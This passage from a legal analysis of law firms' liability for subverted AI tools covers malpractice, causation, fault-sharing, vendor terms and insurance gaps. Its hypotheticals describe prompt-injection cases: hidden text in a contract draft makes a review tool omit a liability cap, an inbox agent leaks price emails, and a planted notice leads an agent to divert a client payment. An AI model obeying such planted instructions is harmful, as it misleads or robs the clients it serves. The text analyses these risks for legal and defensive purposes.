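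The case helps the client less than its fame suggests. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, and he found no custom against radios, since one line supplied them and the others left it to their crews. The Restatement's phrase "normally exercised by lawyers" also ties a lawyer's standard of care more closely to professional practice than a tug owner's is tied to industry custom. Courts do sometimes find a whole profession careless. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. Few courts have gone as far since.

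Hand's reasons matter more here than his famous sentence. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned of dangers that tug crews could learn about "in no other way". But the buyer's lawyer could have learned about the liability cap by reading the contract. So the lack of a screening custom should usually protect a lawyer who read the draft properly and overlooked some white text. It offers little protection to a lawyer who relied on the summary, because lawyers customarily read the contracts they advise on. *Attorney Malpractice* lists reviewing and explaining legal documents among the tasks that can lead to liability.

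*The T.J. Hooper* is a better precedent against a firm whose inbox agent leaks the buyer's price emails. Careful reading can't stop an agent that sends messages by itself. If the vendor supplies an approval setting and the firm leaves it off, the firm has failed to use an easy safeguard against such leaks, and it shouldn't matter much that other firms leave it off too.

### Would the client have got a better deal?

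To prove causation, the client normally has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the lawyer's carelessness. In a malpractice suit over litigation, this requires a "case within a case". Suppose a planted instruction makes a research agent leave out a helpful precedent, and the client loses. The malpractice jury then has to decide whether the client would have won, or settled on better terms, if the lawyer had cited it.

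Some clients have argued for an easier test when the lawyer was working on a deal. The Supreme Court of California rejected that argument in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003). Michael and Deborah Viner had sold much of their stock in their audiobook company and given up their jobs there. Their lawyer, Charles Sweet, led them to believe that the contracts included several protections that were not there. A jury awarded them $13.3 million on seven claims, which the Court of Appeal reduced to about $8.1 million. The Viners had not tried to prove that the buyer would have agreed to better terms, and the Court of Appeal held that they didn't have to.

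The Supreme Court of California reversed that ruling and sent the case back. The Viners had to show that, more likely than not, they would have got a better deal with careful advice, or would have been better off with no deal. They objected that this would force them to get helpful testimony from the other side of the deal, by then their opponents. The court answered that circumstantial evidence is enough and that the other side doesn't have to admit it would have agreed to better terms. It added that difficulty of proof can't justify making lawyers pay for losses they could not have prevented.

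The buyer in the contract example is in much the same position as the Viners, since it signed a contract without knowing what was in it. It has some useful circumstantial evidence. The previous draft had no cap, which suggests the seller was willing to sell without one. The buyer may also have emails describing full protection as essential.

The planted note is evidence too, but it helps both sides. People don't usually hide a term they expect the other side to accept, so the note suggests the buyer would have objected. It also suggests the seller badly wanted the cap and might have refused to drop it. The buyer could respond that it would have refused to deal with anyone it caught hiding terms, but it would then have to show that it would have been better off without the company.

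### A $6 million loss and a $2 million cap

Suppose the buyer pays $15 million for the manufacturing company and then discovers contaminated land that costs $6 million to clean up. The contract makes the seller responsible for the contamination, but the new cap limits the seller's liability to $2 million. The seller pays that amount, and the buyer has to cover the other $4 million.

The lawyer's fault didn't contaminate the land, so the buyer can't claim the whole $6 million. What it can claim depends on what would have happened if the lawyer had pointed out the cap:

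| What the buyer can prove, or the lawyer can show | Damages before any reduction for fault |
|---|---|
| The seller would have dropped the cap | $4 million |
| The seller would have dropped it for an extra $500,000 on the price | $3.5 million |
| The seller would have agreed to a $5 million cap | $3 million |
| The buyer would have walked away from a company now worth $10 million | $3 million |
| The seller would have dropped the cap but could only ever have paid $3 million | $1 million |
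| The buyer would have signed anyway, on the same terms | Nothing |

In the walk-away case, the buyer spent $15 million and has a company worth $10 million plus the $2 million from the seller, so it is $3 million worse off than if it had kept its money. The loss is less than $4 million because the buyer paid $1 million less than the $16 million the company would have been worth without the contamination.

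If the buyer would have signed anyway, the claim fails no matter how careless the lawyer was. An email from the buyer's chief executive saying "close by Friday, whatever they want" would be evidence of that, and could save the lawyer $4 million.

The position of the cap in the contract also matters. If it had its own numbered clause, a lawyer would have found it on an ordinary reading, even if the tool would have missed it in a clean draft. The buyer can then rely on the lawyer's failure to read the draft and needn't prove that the planted note affected the tool.

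Suppose instead that the cap came from a small change to a definition on page 94, and that a careful lawyer could have read the page without noticing its effect. The lawyer's failure to read the draft may then have made no difference. The buyer could still argue that the lawyer should have run a comparison against the previous draft, because the comparison would have marked the change. That is a good argument if deal lawyers normally run such comparisons.

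The buyer could also argue that the lawyer should have screened the file. If the screening would have removed the note silently, this argument depends on whether the note caused the omission. If, in repeated test runs, the tool usually omits the cap with the note and rarely without it, the tool would probably have reported the cap once the note was gone. If it omits the cap about as often either way, removing the note probably wouldn't have helped. The buyer has a better argument if the screening would have alerted the lawyer, because a lawyer who learns that the seller's file contains hidden instructions should read every line of it.

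American courts usually treat causation as all or nothing. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the buyer would have objected to the cap and a 70 percent chance that the seller would then have dropped it. The combined chance is 63 percent, so the buyer recovers the full $4 million. If both chances are 70 percent, the combined chance is 49 percent, and strictly the buyer gets nothing, even though each step was more likely than not. Juries don't multiply percentages like this, but a good defence lawyer will make them consider both steps together.

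England treats the seller's decision differently. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to warn their client, which was buying some shops, that it was losing protection against certain liabilities. The Court of Appeal required the buyer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have tried to renegotiate, but then to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed. The court would base damages on the value of that chance. On the same approach, a 70 percent chance of removing the cap is worth $2.8 million, and a 30 percent chance $1.2 million. This seems fairer than the American rule, since nobody can know what the seller would have done, but it makes solicitors pay for some losses they probably did not cause.

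### Does the attacker's crime excuse the lawyer?

The lawyer will point out that someone else deliberately deceived the tool, perhaps criminally. Under the traditional rule, a person whose carelessness merely gave someone else an opportunity to commit a crime isn't liable for the results, unless the careless person realised or should have realised that such a crime was likely.

The Restatements of Torts, which summarise the law on civil wrongs, limit this defence. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, a third person's crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that kind of act is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless. If a guard leaves a warehouse unlocked and a thief walks in, the guard can't escape liability by blaming the thief, because the door should have been locked to keep thieves out.

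The third Restatement reaches a similar result in two steps. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or enables someone else's misconduct. Section 34 then limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

A firm that lets an agent read strangers' email, search client files and send replies is careless because a stranger might misdirect the agent. If a stranger does, that crime does not excuse the firm. The missing cap leads to the same result for a slightly different reason. Lawyers read an opponent's draft because the opponent may have added harmful terms, and the buyer lost money because of such a term. It makes little difference that the seller's side also tried to hide the term from the lawyer's software.

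The limit in section 34 would matter in an odder case. Suppose that reading the draft would have delayed the purchase until Monday. The lawyer doesn't read it, the client takes ownership on Friday, and an arsonist burns down the factory on Saturday. The lawyer's carelessness is a but-for cause of the loss, but lawyers don't read contracts to protect clients from arson, so the lawyer isn't liable for the fire.

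The lawyer has a stronger defence if the attack happened before an ordinary lawyer could have foreseen it, but that defence gets harder to make every year. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* notes that OWASP, the software security organisation, again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications in its 2025 list. The Law for Lawyers Today also cites two data-breach cases against companies that were not law firms, *Attias v. CareFirst* and *In re Arby's*, in which courts held that companies with reason to anticipate a crime have a duty to protect against it.

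### What courts have decided about hacked law firms

*Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill* is the closest case to a client's suit over a leak by a lawyer's AI agent. Guo, a Chinese dissident, hired the firm to help him seek asylum in the United States. According to his complaint, he warned the firm to expect sophisticated cyberattacks, and it promised to take special precautions. The firm then put his information on its servers and emailed it, against his instructions. In September 2017 hackers got into the firm's system and published his asylum application. Guo sued for $50 million.

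On 20 February 2020, Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss Guo's claims for malpractice, breach of fiduciary duty and breach of contract over how the law firm handled his information. The ruling decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. According to ABA Journal's *Chinese dissident can sue law firm over hack that exposed information online*, Boasberg cautioned that the evidence might later show no negligence. He dismissed the demand for punitive damages and the claims over the firm's decision to stop representing Guo after the hack.

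As The Law for Lawyers Today explains, Boasberg did not hold that failing to stop a foreseeable attack is always enough for a claim. He also relied on allegations that the firm had misrepresented how it would protect Guo's information and had ignored his instructions. A law firm should therefore be careful about assuring clients that its AI tools are safe from manipulation, because a client could use a false assurance to support a similar claim.

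Clark Hill lost another ruling in January 2021, when it tried to withhold its forensic report on the hack. The court rejected the firm's claims of attorney-client privilege and of protection for material prepared for litigation (Meal, Visser and Cohen, 2021, *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Ruling*). A firm that tests a manipulated tool should assume that the client may eventually see the results.

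In *Hiscox v. Warden Grier*, the insurer Hiscox sought more than $1.3 million from its law firm after hackers broke into the firm in 2016. The claim covered legal bills and the cost of analysing the stolen data. Hogan Lovells' *Data breach response liability* (2022) reports that a federal jury in Kansas City cleared the firm on 31 March 2022, after less than two hours. The firm had given Hiscox access to the affected files, and it argued that Hiscox had to analyse them because it owned the data. The verdict may help a firm that is disputing who should pay for the response to a leak, but it doesn't establish how much security a firm needs beforehand.

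### When the attack exposes only data

People who sue law firms over stolen personal details have had mixed results, mostly because they struggle to prove damage. In *Austin v. Fleming, Nolen & Jez*, a criminal broke into a Texas firm's servers in February 2023 and demanded money not to publish client data. A former client sued over the time she spent checking her accounts, looking into credit monitoring and seeking legal advice. Duane Morris' *Data Breach Class Action Review* (2025) reports that the court granted the firm summary judgment in April 2024, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial, because none of this counted as damage.

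Other suits have ended earlier. In November 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed one against the firm Zumpano Patricios because an increased risk of identity theft was too speculative to give the plaintiff standing, the right to sue in federal court. The cost of guarding against that risk didn't give the plaintiff standing either, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Law Firm Defeats Class Action Over May Data Breach* (2025). In January 2025 a Los Angeles judge threw out a suit against Hill Farrer & Burrill and refused to let the plaintiff amend it (Clough, *Hacked LA Law Firm Hill Farrer Beats Suit Over Cyberattack*, 2025).

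Having standing isn't enough to win. Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found but Negligence Fails* (2026) describes a case against a staffing company, A-Line, whose former employees alleged that hackers had published their details on the dark web. In May 2026 a federal court in Michigan found that they had standing but dismissed their negligence claim over causation. Two weeks later, another judge of the same court refused to dismiss a suit by clients of a hacked law firm, which had argued that nobody had suffered actual identity theft (Law360's *Thompson v. Chapman and Associates, PC*, 2026).

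Some of the successful plaintiffs weren't clients. In June 2024 a federal court in Illinois let employees of the food company Mondelez take their claims against Mondelez and its law firm, Bryan Cave, to discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. Duane Morris reports that the breach at Bryan Cave had exposed the details of 51,100 employees. According to Bloomberg Law's *Data Breach Class Action Against Law Firm Moves Forward* (2024), a federal judge in Vermont let a woman sue over the theft of her data from the systems of a firm that had litigated against her. None of these rulings found a firm negligent.

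If an agent leaks the buyer's price emails, the buyer's position is closer to Guo's than to these plaintiffs', because the buyer knows who received the information and can point to what the recipient did with it. But the buyer still has to quantify the harm. Suppose it had offered $14 million, its private limit was $15 million, and after the leak the seller refused to accept less than $15 million. The buyer lost $1 million if the seller would otherwise have taken the $14 million. If the seller's records show that it would have settled for $14.3 million, the buyer lost $700,000. Without such evidence, a jury would have to guess the loss, and the claim may fail even though the leak was careless.

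A client who can't prove a loss may still recover fees. In *Hendry v. Pelland* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that clients who seek only the return of their fees for a breach of loyalty don't have to show that the breach injured them. A lawyer could commit such a breach by hiding a leak from the client to avoid a lawsuit, though a careless leak isn't itself disloyal.

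### Sharing the blame

The lawyer may argue that the buyer was careless too, since most states let a jury reduce malpractice damages for the client's own fault. Under a similar rule in Hand's tug case, the owner of the sunken barges recovered only half its loss from the tugs because the barges were leaky and poorly equipped. But clients hire lawyers because they don't want to study every clause, so a jury should not blame the buyer much for failing to read a contract that its lawyer had just summarised. The buyer would be more at fault if its finance director had noticed the cap and said nothing.

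States also disagree about how to divide a loss between a careless defendant and a deliberate wrongdoer. Suppose a jury finds that the buyer lost $4 million and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the person who planted the note, 40 percent to the lawyer and 10 percent to the buyer.

| The state's approach | What the lawyer owes |
|---|---|
| The lawyer also covers the attacker's share | $3.6 million |
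| The jury compares only the lawyer with the buyer | $3.2 million |
| The lawyer pays only the lawyer's own share | $1.6 million |

Section 14 of the third Restatement's volume on apportionment favours the approach that costs the lawyer most. Someone who is liable for failing to protect another from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court likewise refused to let a store with inadequate security reduce its liability by assigning fault to the gunman who shot a customer. But in *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), Colorado's Supreme Court allowed liability to be divided between a negligent defendant and an intentional wrongdoer.

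The Restatement has the better rule for planted instructions. If lawyers could shift most of the blame to attackers, they would pay least for the most malicious attacks, even though they had neglected their duty to guard against attacks. A lawyer who pays the attacker's share can try to recover it from the attacker, which is realistic if the seller planted the note but probably hopeless if an anonymous criminal did.

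A law firm is normally liable for the carelessness of its lawyers and staff in the ordinary course of its business. If an IT manager mutes the warnings about hidden text, the client can hold the firm liable for the manager's mistake, whereas the disciplinary authority has to show that a lawyer failed in the duty to supervise. Most firms are now organised so that partners who had nothing to do with the work don't have to pay from their own pockets, but the lawyer who did the work remains personally liable. Nobody is liable merely because the software failed, so the client has to identify a careless person.

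### Can the engagement letter rule out a claim?

A firm might want its clients to agree that it "accepts no liability for losses caused by third-party manipulation of AI tools". Model Rule 1.8(h) forbids a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless the client is independently represented in making the agreement. A large company whose in-house lawyers negotiate the engagement letter could probably agree to this term, but someone buying a first business without another lawyer could not. California and New York forbid such agreements even when the client has another lawyer.

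A firm has more freedom to limit the work it takes on, which Rule 1.2(c) allows if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. For example, a buyer might agree that the firm will read the ten most valuable contracts in full and use AI to sort the other 490. If the tool then misses a clause in one of those 490, the firm can argue that it never agreed to read that contract. But a letter that promises advice on the purchase agreement and disclaims responsibility for anything the AI summary omits is in effect an advance waiver of liability.

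The rule also applies when a firm settles a malpractice claim with a client who has no other lawyer. The firm must first advise the client in writing to seek independent advice and allow a reasonable opportunity to get it. A firm would break this rule if it found the missing cap and, the next morning, offered the buyer a $200,000 refund in exchange for a signed release.

### How each side would argue the case

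The buyer's trial lawyer should say as little as possible about AI. The strongest case is that the deal lawyer advised on a $15 million purchase without reading the contract, even though the other side had drafted it and comparing it with the earlier draft would have taken minutes. The buyer can argue that the planted note explains why the summary was wrong but not why the deal lawyer relied on it. Its evidence would include the earlier draft, which had no cap, its own emails insisting on full protection, and anything showing that the seller needed a quick sale.

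The defence should concentrate on what would have happened next, looking for signs that the buyer was determined to close, that the seller had insisted on a cap in other negotiations, or that the buyer would have accepted the risk because it was getting the company cheaply. It could also argue that the buyer should pursue the seller for fraud, since many courts won't let a party use a liability cap to escape the consequences of its own fraud. That argument depends on proving that the seller was responsible for the note. The seller would reply that the cap was clearly visible in a contract the buyer signed.

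The buyer has a much stronger case than the lawyer on breach. The earlier draft also gives it a real advantage on causation, but *Viner* shows how easily a client can lose an award by proving the lawyer's mistakes without proving what the other side would have done. A lawyer who never opened the contract could still win if the buyer's only evidence is its own testimony that it would have held out.

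## Recovering the loss from the vendor or an insurer

After the firm in the diverted-payment example replaces its client's $475,000, it will want to recover the money from someone else. The thief has usually vanished, which leaves the AI vendor and the firm's insurers. Vendors' standard contracts allow little recovery. Insurance may cover considerably more, but insurers wrote much of the policy wording for cases where a person is deceived by a false email rather than where software follows hidden instructions.

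### What vendors promise

Clio sells practice-management software to law firms and owns vLex, the maker of Vincent. Clio's *North American Terms of Service* (2026) offer its AI features "as is" and require customers to use them with human oversight and check the output for completeness as well as accuracy. The lawyer who missed the liability cap would therefore have little basis for blaming Clio for the omission. But Clio also promises industry-standard security, including firewalls, intrusion detection and vulnerability management, and must report a breach within 72 hours of learning of it.

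If Clio breaks its promises on confidentiality, security or backups, the customer can claim up to the amount it paid in the six months before the claim arose, but nothing for consequential losses. The customer waives nearly every other claim. A firm would have to pay Clio more than $79,000 a month for that cap to reach $475,000. If a firm paid for the year in January and its claim arose in September, it paid nothing in the relevant six months, so on a literal reading the cap is zero.

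The cap has one valuable exception, for third-party claims against the customer that arise because Clio broke its confidentiality or security promises. Clio must defend the customer against these claims and cover the loss without limit. A law firm's client is a third party, so if the client demands its money from the firm, the firm could recover the full amount from Clio.

The firm would still have to prove that Clio broke a promise, but firewalls and passwords may work perfectly during this kind of attack. Customers are also responsible for "any disclosure of Content arising out of features enabled by Authorized Users", which fits a firm that switched on an email agent. Clio could also argue that the firm violated its ban on uploading malicious code by uploading the poisoned file, but that argument is weak because a sentence in plain English isn't code in the ordinary sense.

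OpenAI's terms for businesses have a higher cap but a narrower indemnity. The May 2025 version of its services agreement limits OpenAI's liability to twelve months' fees. The exceptions are gross negligence, wilful misconduct and OpenAI's indemnities, which cover only intellectual property claims. If OpenAI breaks its security promises, the customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but only up to the cap. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), from an archive of companies' terms, shows that the version effective in January 2026 kept the exceptions to the cap.

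OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the customer responsible for what agents do, share and spend. The customer's best contract claim may rest on a modest promise in the services agreement that the product will match its documentation. If the manual says that an agent sends only what a lawyer has approved, and a flaw lets the agent add attachments after that approval, OpenAI has broken the promise.

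Beta services offer even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for them at the lower of $1,000 and the last twelve months' fees, and provide no indemnity.

None of these terms has a clause on prompt injection, and neither do Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026). The Thomson Reuters terms define a user's prompts and documents separately, but the underlying model can't reliably tell them apart. LexisNexis comes closer to addressing prompt injection. According to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, it disclaims all liability for harm from relying on material that its AI takes from the open web. The disclaimer would cover harm from relying on a research summary that a hostile web page had slanted.

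### Suing in negligence or over a defective product

A firm that can't recover enough under its contract with the vendor may try to sue for negligence. But Clio's liability cap expressly applies to negligence and strict liability too, and Terms.Law's *When AI Is Wrong, Who Pays* notes that courts generally enforce such terms between businesses.

Even without a cap, the firm would face the economic-loss rule. In most American states, this rule prevents a customer from suing a supplier in negligence for purely financial loss caused by poor performance of their contract, because the two sides could have divided that risk in the contract and set the price to match. The cap doesn't bind the firm's client, which has no contract with the vendor, but courts are also reluctant to let parties without a contract sue over purely financial loss.

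Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. It covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship turbines had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court limited the companies that had chartered the ships to any contract claims they had. The law firm would also have to persuade the court that software is a product. A federal judge in Florida accepted in May 2025 that the Character.AI chatbot could be one, but that case was about a teenager's death.

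The firm might argue that the planted instruction damaged its other property by corrupting its payment records, and that this damage led to the theft. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property, and the firm would also have to persuade the court that changing a single account number is damage.

A misrepresentation claim is a better way around both obstacles. Terms.Law points out that a disclaimer doesn't protect a vendor from liability for fraud. If a salesperson told the firm that hidden text could not affect the tool, despite knowing of tests that showed it could, the firm would have a real claim.

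Few people seem to be trying to recover these losses from vendors. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* (May 2026) cites the AI insurance specialist Testudo as saying that legal AI vendors are not being named in negligence cases over AI output, because their contracts pass the liability to the law firm.

### What the vendor knew

Vendors know that planted instructions can work, and some warn users about them. Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, a help page for one of its agents, tells users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. A warning like this mostly helps the vendor, because the firm can't easily claim that Anthropic hid the risk. A client suing the firm could also quote the page.

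A vendor is in a different position when somebody has reported a specific flaw that it could have fixed. The Vincent flaw was of this kind, and vLex fixed it before PromptArmor published *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*. If a vendor ignored such a report for six months while its customers lost passwords, those customers would have good evidence of negligence and perhaps gross negligence.

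Gross negligence would lift OpenAI's liability cap. Clio's has no such exception, so a customer would have to persuade a court in Vancouver, applying British Columbia law, not to enforce it. But an ignored report of the flaw would also help show that Clio had broken its promise to manage vulnerabilities, which could trigger the uncapped indemnity for a client's claim. The firm therefore needs to find out exactly when the vendor first heard of the flaw.

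### Three policies and the gaps between them

A law firm may have three kinds of insurance that could apply:

| Policy | What it is for | Why it might not cover a subverted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | Clients' claims over negligent legal work | Exclusions for lost client money, theft, cyber events or AI |
| Cyber | The cost of responding to a breach, claims over leaked data, and sometimes diverted payments | A narrow definition of payment fraud, or a low sub-limit |
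| Crime | Theft of money the firm owns or holds | Somebody at the firm approved the transfer |

A sub-limit is a lower maximum for one type of loss within a larger policy.

The missing liability cap belongs under professional liability cover. Kalinich's *Mind Your Business* explains that this cover is meant for claims that a lawyer's mistake caused someone else a financial loss. The leaked price emails could fall under both professional and cyber cover. The diverted payment is the hardest of the three to match to a type of cover.

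In *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, PLLC v. Spinnaker Insurance Company* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi showed how literally a court may apply a cyber policy. A stranger calling himself David Casteel hired the firm to collect a debt, the supposed debtor sent a cheque, and the firm wired $158,425 to the stranger before the cheque came back unpaid. The firm's policy covered "social engineering", the insurance term for deception fraud, but the cover required an employee's "good faith reliance upon an instruction transmitted via email" from an impostor posing as a client, supplier or employee.

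The court dismissed the firm's claim on 31 March 2026. The real Casteel had never been a client, so the stranger who posed as him was not impersonating a client. If the stranger himself had become the client by signing the fee agreement, nobody was impersonating the client.

The firm with the poisoned delivery notice would have even more trouble with that wording. Its AI agent followed the emailed instruction, but an AI agent isn't an employee and doesn't rely on anything in good faith. The bookkeeper and the partner did act in good faith, but they relied on the firm's own records. The firm could answer that a false email misled it into paying, which is the risk it bought insurance against. It could also argue that courts should resolve any ambiguity against the insurer, a principle the Mississippi court accepted, though it found no ambiguity. Another firm sued the same insurer over a $1.5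 million wire, but Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Insurer, Law Firm Settle Wire Transfer Fraud Dispute* (2025) reports that they settled, so that case produced no ruling on the wording.

Even when deception cover applies, it often pays only a fraction of the loss. Hinshaw's *Computer Fraud and Funds Transfer Fraud Coverages Not Triggered by Social Engineering* describes a manufacturer, Mississippi Silicon, that lost more than $1 million to false emails. Its insurer offered $100,000, the full limit for deception fraud. The company failed to get the larger computer fraud cover, which applied only to transfers made without its knowledge or consent, because three employees had approved these transfers. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes a case in which the chief executive phoned the supplier to confirm the new account, left a voicemail,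 and paid when nobody called back. That policy had the same $100,000 limit.

Under these cases, if an AI agent wires the money by itself, the firm can argue that an outsider manipulated its computer and that nobody at the firm consented, so the larger limit should apply. If a partner approves the wire, the insurer can argue that the firm parted with the money voluntarily. Human approval may therefore weaken the firm's claim, but it is still the right precaution because it prevents some thefts and helps in a disciplinary case. The firm should make sure that its deception cover is large enough for the payments its partners approve.

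### Does professional liability cover fill the gap?

Many lawyers will assume that their malpractice policy covers a client's lost money. Insurers have several ways to refuse:

- **Theft.** *Coverage for Negligence Claim Against Law Firm Arising from Wire Fraud Barred* describes a 2021 Florida ruling about a firm whose clients were due to wire $511,500 for a property when they received a fraudulent email. The clients sued for negligence, but the policy's theft exclusion still applied.
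- **Lost assets.** In a Pennsylvania case from August 2025, described in Mondaq's *Policy Exclusions Bar Coverage for Law Firm's Alleged Misappropriation of Client Funds*, the policy excluded claims involving the loss of any property, asset or account.
- **Trust-account shortfalls.** Insurance Business' *National Union Fire escapes defense duty in law firm fee dispute* reports a February 2026 ruling on a policy that excluded both intentional and unintentional misappropriation of client funds. With "unintentional" in the exclusion, an honest mistake may be no answer.

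A client can't necessarily avoid these exclusions by leaving the fraud out of the complaint. According to Traub Lieberman, a company that lost $673,384 in a payment to a false account sued its construction consultant, Galey, for professional negligence without mentioning any email fraud. The insurer pointed to Galey's own initial description of what had happened, and the courts applied the policy's cyber exclusion. CLM approves of the result but says it exposed a "very significant gap" in Galey's insurance. The buyer's trial lawyer in the missing-cap case has good reasons to say little about AI, but that may not preserve the firm's cover if the policy excludes AI.

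An insurer may also deny that the firm provided a professional service. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that insurers could make this argument about a lawyer who relied on AI output without supervising it. The argument should fail in the missing-cap case, because advising a client on a contract is a legal service even when done badly, and the policy's purpose is to cover bad work. The argument is stronger for a bookkeeper's wire, which an insurer could call office administration.

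### AI exclusions and application questions

The law firm Fenwick reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced a generative-AI exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists related forms, which concern bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. These forms don't remove malpractice cover, although a source in the article calls them the "spark" for the exclusions that followed.

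Broader exclusions have begun to appear in lawyers' policies, although most policies still lack them. A broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says the vast majority of law firms' professional policies have no express AI exclusion. Insurance Insider US found the same in May 2026, but also reported that brokers had seen some sweeping exclusions in lawyers' policies. The insurer Hamilton began adding broad AI exclusions to professional policies in 2024, and Berkley has drafted one for incidents "attributable to" the actual or alleged use of AI. Other insurers have added sub-limits for AI claims.

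Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* reproduces a real policy's exclusion for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured. That could leave the buyer's lawyer uninsured for the entire $4 million claim over the missing cap, even though the lawyer's real mistake was failing to read the contract. Haynes Boone adds that a firm may be able to negotiate such wording. A firm could ask the insurer to limit the exclusion to claims caused solely by AI output that no lawyer reviewed, though the insurer would then want proof of review.

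Insurers are asking more questions about AI before they sell a policy. In Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, an executive at Westfield Specialty says the company used to ask professional firms whether and how they used AI. It now also asks which models they use, how they chose them, and what "checks and balances" ensure accurate results. None of those questions covers hostile instructions or an agent's permissions, so a firm could answer them well and still have an agent that an outsider can misdirect.

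A firm must answer an insurer's questions accurately, because the insurer may be able to cancel the policy over a material misstatement. A firm whose inbox agent runs overnight takes that risk if it answers that a lawyer reviews all AI output, since the agent may act before a lawyer has reviewed its work.

English solicitors are much less exposed to these gaps. Their regulator's minimum terms require professional policies to cover civil liability from legal practice, and treat the duty to replace missing client money as a claim even if no client has demanded the money. Insurers can still ask hard questions when the policy comes up for renewal. In *Why Agentic AI Is a Core Enterprise and Governance Risk*, the broker Lockton advises solicitors never to let an agent transfer funds without human authorisation, and to keep audit trails that an insurer can examine.

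### Recovering $475,000

The firm should notify every insurer and the vendor as soon as it discovers the theft. Liability policies commonly forbid a firm to admit fault or pay a claim without the insurer's consent, while the trust-account rules may require the firm to replace the money at once. Clio's indemnity depends on the firm giving Clio sole control of the defence, which the professional insurer will probably want too. The firm needs Clio and the insurer to agree on who controls the defence before anyone answers the client's demand.

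The policy figures and vendor fees in this calculation are illustrative. The firm has a cyber policy with $1 million of computer-fraud cover, a $100,000 sub-limit for deception fraud and a $10,000 deductible, which is the part of each claim that the firm pays itself. Its $2 million professional policy has a $25,000 deductible and excludes the loss of client funds. Its contract with the AI vendor, like Clio's, caps the vendor's liability at six months of fees, and the firm paid $9,000 in the relevant period.

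If the cyber insurer accepts that this was deception fraud, it pays $100,000 − $10,000 = $90,000. The professional insurer pays nothing. The vendor pays at most $9,000, and only if the firm proves a broken security promise and the stolen money doesn't count as a consequential loss. If the vendor pays the full $9,000, the firm's remaining loss is $475,000 − $90,000 − $9,000 = $376,000, or 79 percent of the total. Some policies subtract the deductible from the loss before applying the sub-limit, which would reduce the remaining loss to $366,000.

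Changing one fact at a time gives very different results:

| What changes | Insurer pays | Vendor pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $90,000 | $9,000 | $376,000 |
| The cyber insurer refuses because no employee relied on the email | Nothing | $9,000 | $466,000 |
| A court applies the full computer-fraud cover | $465,000 | Nothing to the firm | $10,000 |
| The professional policy has no exclusion for client funds and pays the claim | $450,000 | Nothing to the firm | $25,000 |
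| The vendor owes an uncapped indemnity for the client's claim | Nothing | $475,000 | Nothing |

Where an insurer pays nearly everything, it would normally take over the claim against the vendor.

The first two results are the most likely in this theft. A partner approved the wire, which makes the full computer-fraud cover hard to get, and nothing suggests that the vendor broke a security promise. Without such a breach, the vendor owes nothing and the firm bears another $9,000.

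Before the theft, the firm could have reduced its loss more by changing its insurance than by negotiating with the vendor. Doubling the vendor's liability cap to twelve months' fees would have increased the firm's recovery by about $9,000. Raising the deception sub-limit to $500,000 would have cut the firm's share of the loss to about $10,000, provided the policy covered false instructions that software follows as well as those an employee believes.
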